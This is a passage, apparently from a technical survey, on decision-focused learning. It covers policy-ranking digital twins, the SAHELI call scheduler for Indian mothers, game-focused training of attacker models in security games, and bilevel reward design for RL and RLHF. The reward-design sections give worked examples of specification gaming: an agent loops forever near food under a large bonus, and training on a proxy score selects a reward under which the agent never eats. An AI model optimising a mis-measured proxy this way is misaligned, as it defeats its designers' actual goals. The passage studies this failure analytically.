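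One of Amad and van der Schaar's examples shows how the best-fitting twin can rank policies backward. An action a changes the state by a − a³ plus noise, and the reward is the state itself. The twin has to be linear, and the data cover actions from −1.5 to 1.5. Least squares gives a slope of −0.35 because the cubic term dominates at the extremes. But the three candidate policies play −0.58, 0 or 0.58 at every step, and in that range larger actions change the state by a larger amount in the positive direction. Playing 0.58 adds 0.38 per step on average, while the fitted twin predicts a loss of 0.20, so it reverses the order of the three policies. Amad and van der Schaar proved that whenever the model class excludes the true dynamics, the best-fitting twin gets the order wrong for some reward and some set of policies, though that reward may not be one anybody cares about.

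Their method first estimates each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation. This trains a network to predict the future reward of each action under the policy, by matching every prediction to the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The twin then simulates each policy for a few steps, and the network supplies the value of the rest. For each pair of policies, let Δ be the difference in value according to the network and Δ̂ the difference according to the twin. The ranking loss is 1 minus the average of

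tanh(Δ/α) · tanh(Δ̂/α),

where α sets how sharply the loss separates the two orders. With α = 1, a pair that differs by 3 has a weight of almost 1, and a pair that differs by 0.1 has a weight of 0.1, so near ties hardly matter. In the main tests, this loss made up 10% of the total and the usual prediction loss the other 90%. The policies are fixed in advance, so there is no solver to differentiate.

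Average regret from picking the top-ranked policy fell from 4.08 to 1.88 across six simulated control tasks and five kinds of network, while the error in predicting the next state rose by 17%. In a simulator of cancer treatment with five plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0 and prediction error rose by 2%. On 11 plans left out of training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, with a standard error of about 18 on each figure.

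The twin learns its ranking from fitted Q-evaluation, so it can inherit that method's mistakes. Amad and van der Schaar compared the twin with fitted Q-evaluation alone on six control tasks, using the best network for the twin on each task. Each method had lower regret on three tasks. Someone who only wants to choose a policy could therefore use fitted Q-evaluation alone. The twin's advantage is that a doctor can inspect the simulated course of treatment and reject it if it looks impossible.

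### Phone calls to mothers in India

The largest field test of decision-focused training for sequential decisions comes from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a small share of the women to encourage them. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called SAHELI chose whom to call from April 2022 until the project ended in summer 2025, and covered more than 350,000 mothers.

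SAHELI treats the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. It models each woman as an MDP with two states, engaged and not engaged. She counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The bandit is "restless" because her state can change whether or not anyone calls. The number of calls per week is fixed.

Finding the best policy for all the women at once is intractable, so the system computes a Whittle index for each woman and calls those with the highest indices. The index is based on a hypothetical subsidy that the planner receives for each week it doesn't call a woman. Her index is the smallest subsidy at which not calling her is as good as calling her.

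Suppose a call helps only when a woman isn't engaged, raising her chance of being engaged the next week from p to p′. If she is already engaged, she stays so with probability q. With a discount factor of 0.9, the index of a woman who isn't engaged is

0.9(p′ − p)/(1 − 0.9(q − p)).

| | p | p′ | q | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Woman B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

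A call is more likely to bring back woman B, but woman A keeps listening for longer once she returns, so the system calls A. If the model predicts q = 0.6 for A, her index falls to 0.49 and the system calls B instead. An error of the same size and direction for B would not change the decision. Two-stage training does not take into account whether an error changes who gets the call.

*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) makes the index differentiable. Once the best action in each state is known, the index and the state values solve a small set of linear equations, so implicit differentiation applies. A smoothed version of "pick the top k" replaces the hard cutoff. Computation grows in proportion to the number of women, whereas earlier methods treated every combination of the women's states as a separate state, and 30 women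 already have about a billion combinations.

They tested the method on ARMMAN's past records, with 18 calls a week among 639 women for seven weeks. The off-policy estimate was that two-stage training led to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, and decision-focused training led to about 50 more. Two-stage training did no better than calling at random. Under decision-focused training, 2.8% of calls went to women who had already given birth, compared with 13% under two-stage training.

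ARMMAN then ran a randomized trial, assigning 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. For six weeks, it made 300 calls a week in each of two groups, using a two-stage schedule in one and a decision-focused schedule in the other. The outcome was the total number of engagement drops over the weeks, so a woman who stopped listening for five weeks counted five times.

| Group | Drops prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction |
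|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% |

The two schedules used the same number of calls and the same kind of predictive model, so the trial isolates the effect of the training method much better than the medicine program in Sierra Leone did. But Verma and colleagues give no p-value or confidence interval for the difference between the schedules.

An earlier pilot with 23,003 women gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in these results. In the pilot, a two-stage schedule prevented 32% of drops compared with no calls (coefficient 0.082, p = 0.044). If that coefficient is the number of drops prevented per woman and the pilot's three groups were equal in size, the number of drops per woman had a standard deviation of about 2.5. With the same variation in the later trial, the gap of 379 drops between the two schedules would have a standard error of about 195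 and a 95% interval from about zero to 760. The benefit of the decision-focused schedule over no calls would be much firmer, at almost three standard errors. Two-stage scheduling prevented 32% of drops in the pilot but 10% in the trial. That difference is as large as the gap between the two methods, though the women and the number of calls per woman may have differed.

A later study tested whether more listening changes what mothers do. It compared women whom the decision-focused system had called with similar women in a control group whom it would have called, and interviewers completed 1,554 surveys. After delivery, 31% of the called women were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24% of the control group (p = 0.04). For iron pills, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.10). Called women also scored higher on knowing their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). These were three questions from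 a longer survey, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The study had no two-stage group, so it is evidence for the calls and the system as a whole, but not for the choice of training method.

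## What changes when the predicted quantity is another agent's behavior?

The phone calls in India changed how mothers behaved, but the mothers weren't trying to defeat the schedule. By contrast, a poacher who learns where rangers patrol will set snares somewhere else.

Researchers model this situation as a Stackelberg security game. A defender commits to a patrol plan, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. The plan gives each target i a coverage pᵢ, the chance that a patrol stops an attack there. If the attacker picks target i with probability qᵢ and a successful attack costs the defender uᵢ, the expected loss is

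Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)qᵢuᵢ.

The defender has to learn q from past attacks. Unlike a travel time, q depends on the decision itself, because attackers react to p.

### A formula for imperfect attackers

A perfectly rational attacker always picks the target with the highest expected payoff. People are less consistent, so many models use quantal response, which makes better targets more likely without making any of them certain:

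qᵢ ∝ exp(λ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the target's value to the attacker. If two targets have expected payoffs of 2 and 1, the attacker picks the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 99% of the time when λ is 5. A common variant, subjective utility quantal response, separates the effect of patrols from everything else:

qᵢ ∝ exp(wpᵢ + φᵢ).

The negative number w measures how strongly patrols deter attackers. The attractiveness φᵢ covers the other influences on where they attack, and a neural network can predict it from features such as animal counts and distance to the park's edge.

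Two-stage training fits a network to past attacks by maximum likelihood, then computes the best patrol plan against the attacks the network predicts. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) instead trained the network to reduce the defender's expected loss, which they call game-focused training.

### A better fit and a worse patrol plan

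Suppose a ranger team spends each day at site A or site B. A successful attack causes a loss of 10 at A and 2 at B, and w is −8. In the past, the team split its time equally, and half of all attacks were at A. The table compares the true attacker with two inaccurate models of the attacker.

| Model | Predicted share of past attacks at A | Time at A under the resulting plan | Actual share of attacks at A under that plan | Expected loss per attack |
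|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attacker | 50% | 68% | 5% | 1.46 |
| First model | 15% | 60% | 17% | 1.69 |
| Second model | 90% | 78% | 1% | 1.57 |

The first model fits past attacks better, with a cross-entropy of 1.03 compared with 1.20 for the second (lower is better). But its plan loses twice as much relative to the best plan, because it leaves the more valuable site underprotected. The second model's smaller loss comes from patrolling A too much.

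As in earlier sections, the choice of training matters when scarce records or a limited model make some error unavoidable.

### Estimating attacks on plans that nobody tried

As in off-policy evaluation, the program has to score a new patrol plan using records of attacks made under old ones. Perrault and colleagues do this with the second formula. For a past game, they take the logarithm of each target's share of attacks and subtract wpᵢ, which gives φᵢ up to a constant. They then put the new coverage into the formula. This works only because attackers are inconsistent, since a perfectly rational attacker would reveal only a favorite target.

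The defender's problem is also nonconvex, so the method finds a local optimum with an ordinary solver, approximates the problem near that point with a quadratic program, and differentiates through the quadratic program as in OptNet.

The estimates depend heavily on w. In the example, a model with w = 0, in which poachers ignore patrols, also predicts that half of past attacks were at A, so it fits the records perfectly. Under this model, the best plan is to spend every day at A, with a predicted loss of 1 per attack. But almost all the poachers would then move to B, and the loss would be 2, worse than with either of the badly fitting models. More records of equal patrols would not reveal the error. Perrault and colleagues note that a defender can estimate w by trying different plans on the same targets. In their simulations, they gave every method the true value of w.

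Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, proved a guarantee on the defender's payoff that requires data on plans close to the truly best one and plans close to the one the model recommends. Since nobody knows the best plan in advance, they advise collecting data on attacks against many different plans instead of many attacks against a few.

Experiments with people support this advice. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed an earlier game in which players chose among 24 separate targets. The more accurate of two attacker models also gave the defender a better result in 91% of comparisons. In the paper's own experiment, 394 people had to find paths through small networks with checkpoints, and accuracy and the defender's payoff were strongly correlated in the expected direction in only 23% of cases. That share was about twice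 as high for models trained on a plan with 86 distinct combinations of risk and reward as for those trained on a plan with 50. The two plans also differed in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

### Tests on simulated and human attackers

Perrault and colleagues compared game-focused training with a two-stage method that used dropout and early stopping to avoid overfitting. The simulated games had either 8 targets and 3 patrols or 24 targets and 9 patrols. By default, each target had 100 features, and the training data consisted of 50 games with 5 attacks each. The researchers ran 28 trials per setting and chose the settings to illustrate differences between the methods.

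Game-focused training usually gave the defender a higher payoff than two-stage training, especially with many features and few attacks per game. The advantage was statistically significant with up to 10 attacks per game, but disappeared at 12 attacks in games with 8 targets and at 14 attacks in games with 24 targets. Two-stage training did better when there were few features. Scarce data doesn't always favor game-focused training, since there was no clear difference with 24 targets and only 10 or 25 training games.

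The second test used records of people playing as attackers in 44 games of each size, with 30 to 45 attacks per game.

| Human data | Largest reported gains from game-focused training | Where the advantage was unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 targets | 28% with 5 attacks per game, 33% with 20 training games | Not significant at any number of attacks per game; two-stage training did better with 5 training games |
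| 24 targets | 66% with 1 attack per game | Borderline with 1 attack per game (p = 0.062) or 30 training games (p = 0.074), significant in the other settings |

The evidence is therefore much stronger for the larger game. But no one played against the new patrol plans. Perrault and colleagues estimated the payoffs by fitting the same kind of attacker formula to the test games, so any difference between people's behavior and that formula would affect the results.

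*Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smuggling routes through networks. In simulations, game-focused training had lower regret than two-stage training, and the gap grew with network size and feature noise. The original method could handle only 40 nodes within a 48-hour limit. Updating a random block of variables at a time made it possible to handle 80 nodes but made decisions slightly worse. Adding the prediction loss early in training and then phasing it out recovered the lost quality.

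### When the opponent already knows the answer

The defender may also be uncertain about what is at stake. A ranger might have to predict where elephants are, while the poachers already know. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, study this problem. Write ŝ for the predicted state, s for the true one and a(ŝ) for the leader's best plan if the prediction were correct. The follower sees both the plan and the true state, and chooses the best response BR(a(ŝ), s). Training maximizes the leader's average payoff

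U(a(ŝ), BR(a(ŝ), s), s).

The leader can therefore be wrong about the stakes, and so about how the follower will respond. This problem differs from performative prediction, where acting on a prediction changes the data, because the elephants' locations don't depend on the prediction.

Most decision-focused training assumes that no one else responds to the decision. A mistake near a tie therefore adds little loss in the routing problems of earlier sections, but it can add a lot in a game. Suppose a perfectly rational attacker values two targets at 0.7 and 0.3, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. With coverage of 69% and 31%, the attacker goes for the first target and succeeds 31% of the time. With coverage of 71% and 29%, the attacker switches to the second and succeeds 71% of the time, so moving two percentage points of coverage more than doubles the defender's expected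 loss.

Handina and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of games, a large share of the leader's plans are close to a boundary where the response changes. With 100 actions per player, at least half of all possible plans are within a distance of 0.005 of one that would provoke a different response. The theorem doesn't cover how much the leader's payoff changes at those boundaries.

Handina and colleagues also give an example where a less accurate prediction leads to a better result. A park has nine cells, with three elephants in the center, none in two cells and one in each of the rest. A ranger who predicts one elephant everywhere spreads patrols evenly, so the poachers attack the center and the ranger's payoff is −2.33. A ranger who predicts nine elephants in the center and none elsewhere spends over half the time there and gets at least −1. The route examples in earlier sections show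 the same mismatch between accuracy and payoff with no opponent, although Handina and colleagues write that it has no analogue for a single agent.

A player may earn more with a false belief than with a perfect prediction. In one of their games, two players with accurate beliefs both settle on an action of 0.5, and the first earns 0.5. If the first player wrongly believes that any action below 0.75 would be disastrous, that belief commits the player to choosing 0.75. The second responds with 0.625, which raises the first player's payoff to 0.617.

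This can't happen in the leader-follower version, because a leader who knows the true state has already chosen the best plan given the follower's response. In this game, the leader could commit to an action of 1 and earn 0.719 without any false belief.

Handina and colleagues ran their experiments on the leader-follower version, using two real datasets, the movements of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia and ridership at 123 Manhattan subway stations. Their hybrid method alternates between training for accuracy and training for payoff, and keeps each round's changes only if they improve the payoff on held-out data. The table shows averages over five training runs. A payoff closer to zero is better.

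| Method | Elephant payoff | Elephant prediction error | Subway payoff | Subway prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | −0.831 | 0.110 | −13.61 | 0.409 |
| Accuracy training, model selected by payoff | −0.785 | 0.118 | −13.16 | 0.559 |
| Training on payoff | −0.404 | 0.433 | −12.83 | 1.104 |
| Hybrid | −0.173 | 0.458 | −12.58 | 0.736 |

The hybrid method cut the average loss by 79% in the elephant game and 8% in the subway game. Training on payoff alone was unreliable in the elephant game, where its standard deviation was 0.483. On the subway data, selecting the model by payoff achieved over 40% of the hybrid's gain without differentiating through the game.

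The attackers in both games were simulated, perfectly rational and fully informed, so the results may not hold against real poachers, who also have to estimate where the elephants are. In a separate simulation, two-stage training did best when animals gathered in two well-separated groups of unequal size, since the ranger mainly needed to identify the larger group.

### Models of people fitted to someone else's payoff

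Game-focused training doesn't predict attackers' behavior more accurately overall. On the human data, its cross-entropy was 2% to 20% higher than that of two-stage training, even where it gave the defender a much higher payoff. In simulations, Perrault and colleagues found that its errors were smaller for the targets that contributed most to the defender's loss and larger for the rest.

As in the earlier roadworks example, those larger errors can lead to worse decisions when circumstances change. In one of the paper's examples, a rational attacker values three targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the defender has one patrol and values all three equally. A model that estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still gives the best plan, which splits the patrol between the first two targets. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, as these games usually assume, half of attacks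 succeed.

If the defender gets a second patrol, a defender using the same model covers the first two targets completely. The attacker then attacks the third and always succeeds, so the defender is worse off than with one patrol. With the correct values, the defender would have chosen coverage of 75%, 75% and 50%, which would have cut the attacker's success rate to 25%.

The defender's stakes also affect the direction of the model's errors. The next table uses the earlier example of an attacker who values two targets at 0.7 and 0.3, with one patrol available. Both estimates in the table are off by 0.1 on each target.

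| Estimated values | What the attacker does | Loss if each target is worth 1 to the defender | Loss if the defender's stakes match the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Attacks the first, succeeds 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Attacks the second, succeeds 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Game-focused training would favor the first estimate for one defender and the second for the other, although both face the same attacker with the same preferences. A defender who borrows the other's model could therefore do worse than with an equally inaccurate one, and neither model reliably describes what the attacker wants. Similarly, a retailer that trains a model of its customers only to maximize profit may badly misjudge those who would buy at any price it is considering, because errors about them don't change its profit.

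## Can a reward function be trained for the policy it produces?

A retailer can set good prices with a model that makes wrong predictions about many customers. Similarly, designers can choose a reward function for the behavior it produces in an agent, even if the function describes their aims poorly.

This is a bilevel problem. Let x be the parameters of a reward function and π*(x) the best policy for that reward. The inner level finds π*(x) by planning or reinforcement learning. The outer level scores the policy with the designer's own measure f, and adjusts x to maximize

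F(x) = f(x, π*(x)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of the outer score is

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂π) · (dπ*/dx).

The first term covers any direct effect of the reward, such as the cost of paying it. The factor dπ*/dx, called the policy response, is how the best policy changes with the reward. Ordinary reward learning leaves out this factor because it fits the reward to data before training a policy.

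A designer who already has a trustworthy measure could use it as the agent's reward. No other reward can produce better results if the agent plans perfectly, but a different reward can if the agent has limited foresight.

### A short-sighted agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares, with food in the rightmost square. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. Eating the food earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and the designer wants the agent to eat as soon as possible. The agent looks one step ahead, takes the action with the higher reward and breaks ties at random.

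When only food is rewarded, every step looks the same to the agent until it is beside the food, so it wanders for 13 steps on average. With a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, it arrives in four. The table shows the average number of steps for agents that look further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Food reward only | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
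| 1 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Never eats |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Never eats |

With the larger bonus, an agent beside the food earns 1.5 by eating now. Stepping back, returning and then eating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 1.67. An agent that looks three steps ahead therefore steps back, and does so again every time it returns. A designer who tested only the one-step agent would see no difference between the two bonuses until they gave the agent a better planner. A penalty of 0.5 for each step to the left would remove the loop.

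In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the optimal reward as the one that gets a particular agent the highest expected score on the designer's measure over a range of environments. They tested this on a simulated animal in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal scored a point for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty.

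They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so it penalized thirst even though the score ignored it. Every reward function that beat the best score-based one also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, because some reward functions made the animal so keen to avoid thirst that it ate too little.

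In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied how many steps ahead an agent planned, from 0 to 9, and tuned its reward separately for each depth. The agent was a simulated bird that searched three dead-end corridors for worms and received a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. The bonus did not help at depth 0, where the bird moved at random, or at depths 8 and 9, where it could always plan a route to the worm. At the depths in between, the gain was large, and some birds did as well as birds that planned two steps further with the true reward.

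In a second test, the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Planner with the true reward | 0.000009 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. It recovered much of what the bird lost by planning with a poor model, but a better model still helped more. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, compares changing the reward with another common remedy for planning only a few steps ahead, which is to estimate the value of the last state in each plan.

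### Following the gradient through the planner

Exhaustive search is impractical when a reward has many parameters. Gradients also fail at first, for the same reason as in route choice. The one-step agent in the corridor goes straight to the food under any positive bonus and stays at the wall under any negative one, so a small change in the bonus has no effect on the policy except at the tie.

Making the agent's choices slightly random fixes this. Suppose it steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x/λ)), where x is the bonus and λ sets the amount of randomness, and always takes food beside it. The policy response is

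dp/dx = p(1 − p)/λ.

With no bonus and λ = 1, this is 0.25. The average trip shortens at a rate of 56 steps per unit of p, so the gradient with respect to the bonus is 14 steps per unit. A bonus of 0.1 cuts the average trip from 13 steps to 11.7.

The choice of λ strongly affects training. At λ = 0.01, the response is 25 at the tie but only 0.005 once the bonus reaches 0.1, so training can take a huge step at one point and almost none nearby.

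Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used this kind of gradient to improve the bird's reward while the bird searched for worms. They computed how the policy responds to changes in the reward with a recursion much like planning. They proved that training converges to a stable point, typically a local optimum. With a separate reward for every observation and action, birds at all planning depths approached the best possible score.

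They also proved that a reward table of this kind can produce the same policies whatever model the planner uses. To test this, they gave the bird a model without the walls between corridors. The bird still reached the best score, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the birds that planned furthest ahead learned slowest.

This result improves the bird's performance but makes the reward harder to interpret. Part of the learned reward corrects for missing walls, so it could mislead a planner with an accurate map. A reader can also learn little from it about what the designer wanted.

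### Learning a bonus during training

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has a different limitation, because it changes by small steps and may never reach the best policy for its reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore differentiate through a single training step. Their agent plays a video game and learns a bonus to add to the game's score. Each round has two updates:

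1. Change the policy's weights from θ to θ′ to increase the score plus the bonus.
2. Change the bonus's parameters η to increase the score J alone, using dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη).

The second factor, the policy response for one update, is easy to compute because the bonus enters the update linearly. The method doesn't need to train a policy to completion for each new reward, but it ignores any effect the bonus has on later updates.

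Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. The bonus improved performance on most games. However, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the bonus and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its standard settings. They also chose games that left the baseline room to improve. The average gain would probably be smaller on new games with settings fixed in advance.

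### When people compare the policy's own behavior

In learning from human preferences, a reward function is fitted to people's choices between two clips of behavior. The clips usually come from the policy being trained, so changing the reward changes the policy and, in turn, the clips people see next. Ordinary reward fitting ignores this effect and treats the clips as fixed.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put this dependence into the outer score. The inner level trains a policy on the learned reward, and the outer level maximizes

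G(x) = E[log P_x(the preferred clip wins)],

where P_x is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice, and both clips come from π*(x). Part of the gradient is ordinary reward fitting. The rest contains the policy response, which they compute by implicit differentiation, as in the earlier methods for training transition models.

They tested the method on a simulated walking robot and on robot arms that open a door and press a button. Simulated teachers compared the clips using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. Over five runs per task, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing preference-learning methods. After half a million steps on the door task, its robot opened the door while one baseline got stuck.

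They also proved that the average squared gradient of the outer score shrinks as 1/T after T updates. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but in practice gradients have to be estimated from samples. It guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and the reward at that point may not be the best one.

A more basic problem is that the outer score measures how well the reward predicts people's choices, which can conflict with how well the agent behaves. Suppose an agent can behave well or badly. People always prefer a good clip to a bad one, and choose at random between two clips of the same kind. The reward scores good behavior g points higher than bad, and the agent behaves well with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

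| Reward gap g | Share of good behavior | Outer score G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 1.2 | 77% | −0.540 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.635 |
| 5 | 99% | −0.684 |

As the agent improves, more pairs are ties, which no reward can predict. The full gradient therefore settles near g = 1.2, where almost a quarter of the behavior is bad. Ordinary fitting treats the clips as fixed and keeps increasing g, which gives better behavior. Including the policy response makes the agent worse here because the outer score doesn't measure how well the agent behaves.

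The robot results suggest that this conflict didn't dominate in practice. The framework also works with other outer measures, so a designer could add a separate check on the quality of the behavior.

### Avoiding second derivatives

As with transition models, the implicit gradient requires inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, which Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, call computationally expensive and unstable. They add a bonus for randomness to the inner problem, with weight λ, which gives the policy response a direct formula:

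dπ*(a|s)/dx = (1/λ) · π*(a|s) · ∂A(s,a)/∂x.

Here A(s,a) is the advantage of action a, or how much better a is than the policy's average in state s. For the one-step agent in the corridor, the gradient reduces to p(1 − p)/λ. The designer can estimate the gradient from samples of the agent's behavior, without knowing how the agent learns.

In one test, an agent crossed four rooms toward one of two goals, and the designer used small penalties to steer it through a chosen square. Across nine settings, the sampled gradient was clearly better than an exact-gradient method in two, about equal in two and worse in five. In one of the two settings where it was better, it scored 0.91 and the exact method scored 0.58, apparently because random variation helped it leave a poor solution with low penalties. In a simulated economy, the sampled gradient raised social welfare by about 25%. A method that used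 only the outer score reached the same level more slowly.

Thoma and colleagues average the outer score over agents with different goals or circumstances. Averaging over agents with different planning depths would be a sensible way to avoid fitting a reward to one planner's weaknesses. In the corridor, it would reject the bonus of 0.5 and keep the bonus of 0.1. But their guarantee wouldn't cover this use, because it assumes every agent comes close to the best policy for its reward.

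Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the policy response altogether. They train the reward and a policy π together to minimize

L(x, π) + ρ · [V_x(π*(x)) − V_x(π)],

where L is the outer loss and V_x is a policy's value under the learned reward. The bracket measures how far π falls short of the best policy for that reward, and ρ sets the penalty for the shortfall. At each step, the program finds an approximately best policy and compares the rewards it collects with those that π collects. This needs only first derivatives.

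A larger ρ keeps π closer to the best policy but requires smaller steps. Under the guarantee, cutting the allowed shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps. With a second penalty, based on the Bellman equation, the same cut takes only about three times as many steps, but this penalty uses a different measure of the shortfall.

They tested the method on three Atari games, using each game's score to decide which clip was better. The method matched the standard method's final performance on Seaquest, with more stable training, and did better on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man.

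Shen and colleagues also connect the bilevel problem to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If each response is a single action and training penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model, the best policy has a known formula. Substituting it into the outer loss gives the DPO loss, except that DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, while the bilevel version needs comparisons of the current policy's responses. For a language model, that would mean collecting new judgments as training proceeds.

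Recent theory has reduced the number of samples these methods need. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the first bound for policies with adjustable parameters. Under that bound, a tenfold increase in accuracy takes 1,000 times as many samples. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, lowered that factor to about 100 without using second derivatives.

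Language models motivate much of this work, but there is little evidence on them. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) asks whether a model could learn a reward from unlabeled data and then train on it, instead of only learning to predict the data. The outer level learns the reward, and the inner level trains the model with policy gradients. The method was tested on tabular classification and model-based reinforcement learning, which are much smaller problems than training a language model.

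### Can the designer's score be trusted?

All these methods rely on the outer score, which was reliable in the experiments. The animal, bird and video-game tests used known scores. The human-preference tests used simulated judges with access to the true reward, and the researchers could also check the final policies against that reward. Designers who rely on real people usually can't make that check.

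This kind of training can produce behavior the designer doesn't want if the outer score is a poor measure of the designer's goal. Suppose the corridor's designer can't observe eating and instead measures the share of time the agent spends beside the food. An agent that looks four steps ahead spends a quarter of its trip there with the bonus of 0.1 and about half its time there with the bonus of 0.5. The outer level would select the larger bonus, and the agent would never eat. Because bilevel training searches for rewards that raise the measured score, it can lead to this kind of failure even when the designer's first choice of reward would have avoided it.

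If the measure is reliable but slow or expensive, a learned reward could be more useful because it would give the agent frequent feedback between evaluations. But the designer could also fit several rewards with standard methods, train a policy on each, and keep the reward whose policy scores best on the measure. In the subway security game, choosing among ordinary models by payoff gave a good part of the gain. Chakraborty et al. and Shen et al. compared their methods with standard preference learning, but not with this simpler alternative.

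## Which results carry over to learning rewards from human preferences?

Developers who train an AI system on human preferences seldom have a measure of the result that they trust enough to optimize directly, so they learn a reward from people's choices and then optimize a policy for it. If the effects of every action are known and the planner is exact, optimizing the policy is the same mathematical problem as choosing a route, but learning a reward from choices is much less like learning travel times by timing trips.

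### Policies as corners of a polytope

When the transition probabilities are known, a policy's value is r·y, the rewards r weighted by the policy's occupancy measure y. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible occupancy measures as a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, and each reward function as a linear function on it. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are up to 59,049 corners.

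| Choosing a route | Planning in an MDP |
|---|---|
| Travel time of each road segment | Reward for each action in each state, with the sign reversed |
| Route | Occupancy measure |
| Chosen segments must connect | Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals |
| Shortest-path solver | Exact planner |

Planning is therefore contextual linear optimization with costs c = −r. If r̂ is the learned reward and y(r) is the occupancy measure of the best policy under r, the regret is

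r·y(r) − r·y(r̂).

Each policy at a corner has its own normal cone of reward vectors, and regret is flat within a cone, as it was for routes. With the signs reversed, the SPO+ loss becomes

SPO+(r̂, r) = max over y of {(2r̂ − r)·y} − (2r̂ − r)·y(r).

As before, this is the regret of the truly best policy under a reflected reward, here 2r̂ − r.

The bound on regret from prediction error also carries over. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so if every entry of r̂ is within ε of the true reward, regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2, while the highest possible value is 10 if rewards range from 0 to 1.

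### Rewards that lead to the same policies

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as doubling every travel time did for routes. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged. A designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). No policy controls where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

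In the corridor from the previous section, the food was four steps away and γ was 0.9. Let Φ be the food's discounted value from each square, which is 0.729 at the start, then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on the next three squares, and 0 once the trip ends. With this Φ, each step toward the food earns 0 and each step away earns a penalty. The value of going straight to the food falls from 0.729 to 0, and the value of turning back once after the first step falls from 0.590 to −0.139, so both fall by 0.729.

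The agent that looks only one step ahead wandered for 13 steps on average without this shaping, but goes straight to the food with it. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to leave behavior unchanged only when the planner is exact. The earlier bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right, which left some agents stuck, was not potential-based.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling, a change called redistribution, or some combination. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to state A or B with equal chance, a reward of 0 for A and 10 for B has the same effect as 5 for either. But if the action always leads to A in a new environment, the first reward function gives 0 and the second gives 5. Redistribution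 therefore preserves the policy order only where the transition probabilities stay the same, whereas shaping preserves it in every environment.

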